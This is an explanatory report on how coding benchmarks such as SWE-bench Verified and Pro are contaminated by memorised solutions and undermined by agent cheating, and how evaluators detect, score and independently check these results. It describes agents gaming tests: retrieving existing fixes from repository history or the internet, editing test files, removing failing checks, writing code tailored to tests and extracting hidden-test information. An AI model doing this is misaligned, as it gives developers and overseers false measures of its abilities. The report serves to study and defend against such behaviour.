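All three models reproduced parts of the gold patch or the exact wording of the issue for at least some tasks. In `django-11451`, the task is to stop Django from searching its database for a user when no username is given. GPT-5.2 received the task ID and a fragment of the issue. It named the right file and function and gave the new condition from the gold patch, `if username is None or password is None`, although the fragment didn't mention passwords.

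However, the patch that GPT-5.2 wrote from memory contains a bug. It puts the condition a few lines too early, before Django has checked whether the website identifies people by something other than a username, such as an email address. If a website that uses email addresses passed one to Django as an email rather than as a username, Django would reject a correct login. An agent that ran the existing tests might well notice the bug and move the condition, so imperfect recall can still be useful.

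Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of the username task, `django-11099`, and produced the correct patch, including the line numbers. Its patch kept the `^`, as the programmer's did, instead of using the `\A` that Grosse's bug report proposed. Its version of the bug report was less accurate because it also used the programmer's pattern instead of Grosse's.

Recall matters more when the task description omits something the tests require. The hidden tests for `django-14725` use a new option called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the task included a guess that Django had added an option of that name "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1, which was still in development at the task's starting point. A programmer with only the old repository and the issue could not have known the name.

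These examples show that the models had seen the later code, or text about it, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI does not say how many tasks produced strong evidence. It found signs that models do better on tasks they have seen, but gives no figure. In the username task, the bug report already contains a working fix, so a model that remembers the gold patch gains almost nothing.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common recall is. Experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked its answers for correct details they had not yet revealed. Every model tested supplied such details on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and recalled actual code from the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes answers that only named the right file or function, which a model familiar with Django might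 guess.

### How much recall adds to a score

A common test gives a model the issue but no code and asks which file needs to change. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) ran this test on ten models in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. The best, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On tasks from popular repositories outside SWE-bench, no model scored above 53%.

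A model can guess the right file without having memorized it. Grosse's report names the part of Django that contains the username checks, so anyone who knows how Django arranges its files could find them. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the issues that mention a file path, which make up 27% of SWE-bench Verified, and still found a large gap. The models also did worse on newer issues from the same 12 repositories, which is harder to explain by general familiarity with the projects.

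The gap in scores between benchmarks depends heavily on how researchers count correct answers. Prathifkumar and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name every file the original programmer changed, using only the issue text. It succeeded on 65% of SWE-bench Verified and 12% of BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects. When one correct file was enough, the results were 73% and 43%. Part of the larger gap could arise because repairs in BeetleBox involve more files.

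The study also used SWE-rebench, a benchmark that continually adds new tasks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could see a list of the repository's files and needed to name only one correct file, it did slightly better on SWE-rebench's January 2025 tasks (87%) than on SWE-bench Verified (84%). But it did better on SWE-bench Verified when it had to produce file names from memory.

Chen and colleagues came closer than these studies to scoring agents on the benchmark itself. They disguised the repositories and had agents attempt the tasks as usual. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Software translated the agent's commands and edits back to the original names so that the normal tests could grade the result.

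| Model | Tasks | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 110 SWE-rebench tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% |

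Most of the drop came from the new names. Agents also had to search more. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, but submitted the same patch both times. Gemini's large drop can't be compared with the others because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall.

The last row of the table is a check on whether the disguise simply makes tasks harder. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of the 110 new tasks both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The result supports recall as the explanation for that drop, but the same proportional drop on the new tasks would be only four or five tasks, which is small enough that chance could have hidden it.

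For the three models tested on all 500 tasks, familiarity with the repositories therefore raised scores by about 6 to 11 percentage points. Some of this gain comes from ordinary knowledge of Django, which would also help a human programmer, rather than from remembered solutions. The test may also miss some remembered solutions, because a model may still recognise a bug after the names are changed. The researchers did not test any of the leading models of late 2026, whose training data probably includes more copies of these tasks.

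Another approach is to use tasks that are newer than the training data. *SWE-rebench* (2025) runs every model five times in the same simple scaffold and marks leaderboard results that may be contaminated. But a lower score on new tasks doesn't by itself show contamination. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on the new tasks, and much of that difference may be because the new tasks are harder.

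### Keeping solutions out of training data

OpenAI recommends that benchmark publishers put their files behind a password so that programs collecting training data cannot read them. It also recommends including a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to remove any document containing it. A canary works only if people who copy the benchmark keep the string and developers filter for it. Canaries do little for SWE-bench, because the fixes are also in Django's own code, which has no canary and which developers have good reason to train on.

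Benchmark makers can avoid this by writing original tasks. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) notes that Datacurve wrote new reference solutions for DeepSWE and did not add them to the public projects. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) introduces 100 newly written tasks, 76 of them private. It also compares the tasks with 93 public datasets to make sure they do not resemble existing ones.

Benchmark makers can also compare a model's scores on the public tasks with its scores on a held-out split, which they keep private. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that scores much higher on the public tasks was probably trained on them. But testing a company's model usually means sending the private tasks to that company's servers, so keeping them out of later training data depends partly on the company.

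When OpenAI used its questioning procedure on SWE-bench Pro in February, no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. Later models may have been trained on more of the benchmark. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes in SWE-Bench Pro V2 were public before the models they tested were trained, so recall may have contributed to the scores above 99%.

### The repository-history flaw

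An agent that cannot remember a solution may still find it during the test. METR defines cheating as improving a test result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task within the expected limits. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes two forms. In one, the agent uses information that would not exist in the real situation, such as another programmer's later fix for the same bug. In the other, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task, for instance by writing code that works only for the values in the tests.

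The best-known case of the first form became public in September 2025. SWE-bench's setup program returned a repository's files to an older version without fully removing the later history. An agent that searched this history could find the change that had fixed the bug. The Star's *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn* (2025) reported that Jacob Kahn, a manager at Meta's AI research lab FAIR, had described in a GitHub post "multiple loopholes" in SWE-bench Verified.

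Members of the SWE-bench team replied that they had believed their software hid the later history. They said only recent models had begun to use that history, and that this had affected a tiny fraction of runs. But the team had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check older runs, so nobody knows exactly how many results were affected.

CAISI later used a language model to search its own records for cheating and had people confirm the findings. The records covered five models, each of which attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at the repository's later history, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. OpenAI's o3 solved two tasks by reading newer versions of the code online. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by removing a failing check or writing code to suit the tests.

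Five tasks out of 498 would change a score by 1 percentage point. CAISI warned that its search could have missed some cases, but its results suggest that cheating had little effect on these models' scores in 2025. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were more common. For example, o4-mini edited the test files in eight tasks, but this had no effect because the grading program restores those files before grading.

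The SWE-bench team removed the later history from its containers and made further corrections in early 2026. SWE-bench Pro had the same flaw. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI developer Poolside, describes finding it in another benchmark, Multi-SWE. A repair helps only those who download the new containers. Agents at the code-editor company Cursor were still finding fixes in the history after the repair because Cursor was using older copies of the containers.

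### How often newer models cheat

By 2026, cheating could change scores by far more than a point. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor had a language model review 731 maximum-effort runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model could not see which runs had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the existing fix, usually from the public internet, instead of working one out.

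Cursor then removed the history, blocked almost all internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the restrictions moved Opus 4.6 at maximum effort from 15th to 8th among the 18 combinations of model and effort level.

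Cheating affects the score much less than the share of passes that involve it would suggest. Cursor's figures imply that Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in about 400 successful runs, but its score fell by only about 100 tasks' worth. It could apparently solve most of the other 300 by itself. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the original SWE-bench Pro, where a leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of them, so about a third of the passes had depended on copying.

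Cursor has an interest in these findings because it promotes its private benchmark as less vulnerable. But it also reported that its own model's score dropped the most on SWE-bench Pro, and Dan and colleagues' figures support Cursor's main result.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, compared several generations of models at Scale AI. They counted a pass as cheating only if the record showed how the agent had cheated, that it had done so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. For SWE-bench Pro, they compared tasks that each company's models had passed:

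| Model | Tasks compared | Share with a cheating pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Some models made several attempts at a task, and the task counted if even one attempt passed by cheating, so these figures are not shares of all attempts. The tests also differed in how much internet access and repository history the agents had. The 73% for Fable 5 therefore can't be used to correct the 80% that Anthropic published, which came from a different set-up.

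A model that stops cheating may fail a task it would otherwise have passed, and that task then drops out of the comparison. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 cheated on 12 of those 13. But on the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 still cheated on 67% and Fable 5.1 on 11%, so most of the improvement is real under these test conditions. Luo and colleagues do not establish what caused it. Developers may have trained the newer models not to cheat, or the models may have had fewer opportunities to do so.

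Cheating is rarer where answers are harder to find. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same researchers found cheating on 13% of the compared tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and on less than 5% for the Claude models.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in METR's tests than any public model METR had tried in the same scaffold. In some tasks, it extracted information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI had described similar behaviour in the model's system card. OpenAI tried the model on coding requests from its own employees, and in about 1 in 400 requests it took an action that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI attributed this to the model being overeager and reading instructions too permissively.

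Instructions also affect how often models try to cheat. Jain found that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts, and METR believes that the wording of the scaffold's prompt and the task matters. If an agent has internet access and no instruction against looking up the fix, it arguably breaks no rule by doing so, and reusing an existing fix is sensible in ordinary work. The score is still misleading, because it is supposed to show how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed.

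### Detecting and scoring cheating

Evaluators look for cheating mainly in the transcripts, the records of each command an agent ran and the output it received. A test can produce thousands of these, and CAISI advises using language models to read them, because spot checks by people can miss rare behaviour. Luo and colleagues used several stages:

1. A program searches the transcript for warning signs, such as use of the repository's history or connections to outside websites.
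2. A language model reads the transcript and decides whether the pass was legitimate.
3. A second model argues against that decision.
4. If the two disagree, another model decides.

Two of the researchers also sorted 39 transcripts by hand into legitimate passes, cheating, and unearned passes with insufficient evidence of cheating. They agreed on 31, and the automated process classified all 31 the same way. One researcher was consistently stricter on the other eight, so even people who read the whole record can disagree about how to classify a pass.

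Researchers can also design tasks that expose cheating. NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered benchmark tasks so that no honest solution could pass and any pass was proof of cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The experiment shows what models do when a task cannot be solved honestly, which is unusual in a benchmark.

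Once evaluators have found the cheating runs, they have to decide how to score them. Cursor's figures for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro show how much depends on the choice:

- Count them as passes: 87.1%
- Count them as failures: 0.37 × 87.1% ≈ 32%
- Leave them out: 236 remaining passes / 330 remaining runs ≈ 72%
- Run all tasks again without access to the fixes: 73.0%

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This gives agents no credit for work they did not do, but it can make a model look much less capable than it is, which matters when a developer uses the result to choose safeguards. Excluding cheating runs gave nearly the right answer for Opus 4.8, but this method works only if the agent cheats on tasks that are otherwise typical. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding them removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon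 ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it handled cheating.

Rerunning the tasks is the best of these options when the evaluator can close the leak. Epoch AI tests agents on SWE-bench Verified without network access and removes all history after the original issue. Dan and colleagues block every connection except the one to the language model. They also grade each patch in a fresh container, because some agents that could not download a piece of software had built a fake version outside their patch. Those attempts passed in the agent's own environment but failed in the fresh container.

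Restricting access to the internet and a project's past history makes a test less realistic, since programmers normally use both. Cursor compromised by letting agents download software packages from an approved list. Evaluators also have to run agents again to check that a fix to the test works. Luo and colleagues describe a fix that blocked the method an agent had used before but left the same information available by another route.

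## Who checks the scores

Anyone who pays for access to a released model can run it on a public benchmark without asking the developer. Several organisations do this regularly and publish the results. Others collect records of tests that teams ran themselves, or use tasks they keep private. A few examine models before release. They need the developer's cooperation, and the developer usually has some control over what they publish.

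University researchers check some scores. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, includes Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a 50-task version of the benchmark. Two government institutes, CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in Britain, also check scores.

| Checker | Who is behind it | What it runs | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench leaderboard | The benchmark's creators | Models in mini-SWE-agent, and systems that teams test and submit | Scores, patches and logs |
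| Epoch AI | A non-profit with large donors | 484 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Scores, prompts and settings |
| Artificial Analysis | A private company | Three coding benchmarks | Scores, cost, running time, refusals and cheating rates |
| Scale AI | A data company | Public and private sets of SWE-bench Pro | Scores on each set |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Princeton researchers | Several benchmarks for agents | Scores, tokens used and cost |
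| METR | A non-profit with many donors | Long software tasks, sometimes on unreleased models | Time horizons and reviews of developers' risk reports |
| CAISI and the AI Security Institute | The US and British governments | Tests of released and unreleased models | Selected findings, such as CAISI's study of cheating |

### Submitted results and their logs

Many results on the SWE-bench leaderboard come from teams that tested their own systems. Each submission must include the patches, a description of the system, the test logs and a record of the agent's reasoning, according to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, a summary of the leaderboard's archive. Outsiders can download this material and grade the patches again. *UTBoost* and *SWE-ABS* both found wrong code among the passing patches in leaderboard submissions.

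Someone reading the logs may find a grading error or an agent that looked up the fix, but cannot tell how many times a team ran the benchmark before choosing a result to submit. Runs that SWE-bench's own team performed or checked directly avoid this problem, and SWE-bench labels them.

Companies supplied most of the submissions to the archive before November 18, 2025. Since then, the archive has accepted submissions only from academic and research teams, so a company can no longer have its launch score checked this way.

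### Running the models again

The SWE-bench team also runs its own comparison of models, testing each one in mini-SWE-agent with only a command line. The team fixes faults in this set-up but does not tune it to raise scores. It warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text and set the temperature to zero where possible, while version 2 uses the model's built-in method for calling tools and does not set the temperature.

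Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its computers. The omission could raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if the model solved every other task and failed these 16. The real effect is probably tiny, since models solved 11 of the 16 in the SWE-bench team's runs, and dropping all 16 lowers GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

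Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits mattered much more. When it retested the main models it evaluates, their scores rose significantly, though the models had not changed. Its default chart now omits the older results. Those results partly reflected weaknesses in Epoch AI's old set-up, so they could not by themselves prove that developers had exaggerated.

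Vals AI also gives models only a command line. It notes that the benchmark takes a lot of computing power to reproduce. Newer tests can be expensive too. Anthropic reported a cost of $44.70 per task for Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. At that rate, three attempts at each of FrontierCode 2.0's 132 tasks would cost about $17,700 for one model at one setting.

Artificial Analysis tests complete agents and lists the same model separately for each scaffold or effort level. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an average of three benchmarks, with three attempts per task: FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1, and a set of 124 questions about how a repository's code works. The benchmarks count equally, so one of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks affects the index as much as two FrontierCode tasks.

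Artificial Analysis scores an attempt as zero if it runs out of time or ends in a safety refusal. If the developer's safety system caused the refusal, Artificial Analysis retries up to ten times before recording the zero. If another model takes over, the answer counts. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of attempts that ended in refusals, so readers can work out the most that refusals could have lowered the index score. For example, if 2% of attempts ended in refusals, they can have lowered the score by at most 2 points.

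Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* includes a cheating rate, the share of attempts that would have passed if a check had not found cheating. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 checks the full transcript of every passing attempt. An agent that searches for a published solution, finds nothing and then solves the task itself still passes.

Artificial Analysis also uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to grade the repository questions and parts of FrontierCode. Models from two of the ranked companies therefore help determine the ranking. Artificial Analysis has published the repository questions and the grading set-up, so outsiders can test for favouritism there, but not on FrontierCode's private tasks.

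The index is also hard to follow over time. It began in May 2026 and had reached its eighth version by November. Of the original three benchmarks, only the repository questions remain, and their grading has changed.

The Princeton leaderboard reports the tokens each agent used and lets readers recalculate costs at different prices. Its 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified is cheaper to run than the full 500-task benchmark, but its scores are much less precise. At a score of 80%, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the full benchmark.

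### Private test sets

A private test set can show whether a model's success extends to tasks it is unlikely to have seen. Scale AI tests models on the public part of SWE-bench Pro and on a set of 276 tasks from start-ups' private code. According to the coding-tools company Morph, Muse Spark 1.1 scores highest on both, with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the private one.

The 10-point drop is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model may have seen some of the public solutions, or the start-ups' tasks may be harder. Outsiders cannot inspect the private tasks to find out, or to check whether those tasks have the same faulty tests as the public ones.

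Scale AI has an interest in how Muse Spark scores because Meta, which makes the model, bought 49% of the company in 2025. However, the lower private score hardly helps Meta, and Meta's stake alone is not a reason to doubt the result.

Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private but lets Artificial Analysis run them, so a second organisation can check whether a score is repeatable. This only partly solves the problem of secrecy, because both organisations use the same hidden tests and grading criteria, and a mistake in those would affect both results.

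The arrangement has also made the scoring rule clearer. A change that clears every blocker earns at least 70% of the credit for its task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, so it cleared the blockers on between 49% and 70% of the tasks.

### Reported and reproduced scores

Developers' scores are hard to compare with outside ones because checkers often have no result for the newest models. Morph found no entry on either of Scale AI's boards for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The highest developer-reported SWE-bench Pro score that Morph lists is 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, while the highest score on Scale AI's public board is 61.5%, for Muse Spark. These scores come from different models and different set-ups, so the 28-point difference cannot show how much lower either developer's scores would be in an outside test.

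Within each pair below, the model and benchmark are the same. The two 2026 pairs use Terminal-Bench-Science, and the 2025 pair comes from Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*.

| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Other score | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench-Science (2026) | 29.0% | 30.0%, public leaderboard | Anthropic's own set-up, compared with three runs in Claude Code |
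| Claude Fable 5, Terminal-Bench-Science (2026) | 24.7% | 21.4%, OpenAI's launch table | OpenAI gives no source, but probably used the leaderboard |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified (2025) | 77.2% | 69.8%, Vals AI | Anthropic's prompt asked for heavy tool use and new tests |

The Terminal-Bench-Science gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and Opus 5 did slightly better on the public leaderboard than in Anthropic's own test. The Fable 5 figure is also weaker evidence because a competitor published it.

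The 7.4-point gap for Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be chance on 500 tasks. Either Anthropic's prompt or Vals AI's minimal scaffold, if Vals AI used that scaffold for this model, could account for much of the gap. Nobody has published a test that changes one of these settings at a time. To show that Anthropic misreported the score, a checker would have to use Anthropic's settings and still get a much lower result.

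A third comparison from 2026 concerns the pace of progress rather than a single model's score. Anthropic measures how quickly its models are improving with an index that combines benchmark results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had put recent progress at about 1.7 times the earlier rate in a system card, while METR estimated about 1.9 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic was using only internally, so ordinary customers could not have collected the same data.

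### Access before release

METR tests unreleased models and reviews developers' arguments about risk, often with little time or information. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but the set was too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR judged that the improvement roughly followed the existing trend, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported this. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

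OpenAI gave METR more access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without safety filters. But the model cheated so often that METR could not reliably estimate its time horizon. METR still concluded that the model's software abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had supplied.

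A review of a developer's reasoning can be valuable even without new tests. In May, METR (2026) examined the automated research part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and question wording, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

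METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Government institutes can do similar work with public money, but they too generally need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

### Who pays the checkers

METR relies on donations and accepts no money from AI companies, but these companies give it free use of their models, which would otherwise be a large expense. The British AI Security Institute is one of its funders, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice.

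METR's head, writing as elizabethbarnes, once listed this free access among the organisation's conflicting incentives, along with donations from individual employees of AI companies. METR has since stopped accepting donations from employees of the leading companies, but it still depends on the free access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses.

Epoch AI has closer financial ties to developers. Its *Funders* lists about $48 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving since 2022, nearly half of it in October 2026. It also lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It discloses these interests and wants full editorial control over anything it can publish from a project. Its detailed account of its SWE-bench method is probably a better safeguard, because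 sceptical readers can repeat the test.

Artificial Analysis gives a similarly detailed account of how it calculates scores, but its methodology does not cover who its customers are.

### What developers can withhold

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR said they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review, and it remained free to publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

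Anthropic had even broader rights over a METR review in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

That month, Anthropic announced looser terms for future work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the six employees company equipment and space in its offices. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

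The first large assessment from inside Anthropic followed in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

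METR also describes broader terms than Anthropic's announcement does, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just certain categories of it. The work had begun in August, so older terms may have applied.

The redactions matter because the public evidence leaves a lot of room for disagreement. METR's main estimate from the benchmark index was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

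Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some details could help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power Anthropic uses. It argues that giving outsiders deep access and letting them publish reasoned conclusions is better than the alternatives. METR partly agrees. Its post on GPT-5.6 Sol called it "very reasonable" for developers to check such reports for trade secrets.

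The blogger SE Gyges doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its cooperation at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff from assessing Anthropic.

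METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. METR published a critical review in May, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. But a willingness to criticise does not give METR the power to demand documents or stop a release. A bank supervisor, which Anthropic offered as a comparison, has legal authority that the bank cannot take away.

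Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, also wants evaluators to publish more. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which Cotra wrote before the November assessment appeared, argues that outside scientists should be able to examine the evidence and reach their own conclusions. Cotra adds that publication exposes evaluators who do poor work or are too friendly to the company, but accepts that some trade secrets must be left out. The November assessment fell well short of the transparency Cotra wants because most of the key evidence was missing.

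Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A public coding benchmark is much easier to repeat than an investigation inside a company. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the assessment was worth having even with them, and supported a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Officials could then read the full evidence without Anthropic revealing it to its competitors.

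## Whether code that passes the tests is usable

Outside checkers can confirm how many tasks a model passes, but maintainers may still reject a change that does exactly what the issue asked, because they will have to read the code and build on it for years. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks as if they were ordinary pull requests. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how strict they were with human code.

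### How the maintainers reviewed the changes

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The agents' changes came from tests that Epoch AI had already run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

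The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes on GitHub, 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 that had failed. They decided whether to accept each change or ask for revisions, gave a reason, and estimated how close the change was to being ready. METR also gave them 47 of the human-written gold patches.

METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change, but a maintainer might still have guessed by remembering an old fix or recognising habits typical of AI-written code.

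On average, the share of tasks with an acceptable change was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. METR's figures also give an approximate acceptance rate for the passing changes:

- Attempts: 5 models × 95 tasks = 475, or about 465 without the 2% that had corrupted files
- Passed the tests: 265 / 465 ≈ 57%
- Passed the tests and satisfied a maintainer: 57% − 34.9 points ≈ 22%
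- Share of passing changes that maintainers accepted: 22 / 57 ≈ 39%

### Why the human acceptance rate matters

The 39% makes the agents look worse than they were. The projects had already merged all 47 human fixes, yet maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the review. Maintainers disagree about style, and a project's standards change over time. The reviewers also worked without the automatic checks that usually accompany a pull request. They reviewed the AI-written changes under the same conditions, so some of those rejections probably had little to do with the agent.

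An agent that wrote code as good as the human fixes would therefore have had only about 68% of its changes accepted. METR divides the agents' results by 68% to correct for this. The correction raises the acceptance rate for changes that pass the tests from 39% to about 57%, and shrinks the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate from 34.9 to 24.2 points.

The 68% rate is uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 17 points if the true rate were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%. The gap is therefore real, but 24.2 points is only a rough estimate of its size. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so that person's strictness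 may explain part of the difference.

Some of METR's choices favoured the agents. It removed leftover debugging files from their changes and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. But a maintainer who recognised an old fix might have been more likely to accept it, which would have made the agents look worse by comparison.

METR counted every change that failed the tests as unacceptable. To check this assumption, it looked at the 31 failing changes that maintainers had reviewed, which covered 27 tasks. The tests had rejected valid code on only one of those tasks, and METR's results were similar when it corrected for that error rate. OpenAI found far more unfair tests in its audit, but it examined only tasks that o3 had trouble with, and METR's 27 tasks were not a random sample either.

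### Why maintainers turned changes down

The maintainers could choose among three main reasons: the change didn't fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Stronger tests could catch the first two kinds of error, but tests of what the software does cannot detect the third, because badly organised code can still behave correctly.

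The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not really fix the issue. Maintainers accepted few additional changes from Claude Opus 4, though many of its attempts failed only on code quality, where the older model's attempts had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, so two models with similar test scores could leave a maintainer with different amounts of work.

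The maintainers' acceptance rate also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR considers this weak evidence. When it included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR also estimated 50% time horizons from the same data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but the time horizon is clearly shorter when based on the maintainers' decisions.

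### An earlier result on larger changes

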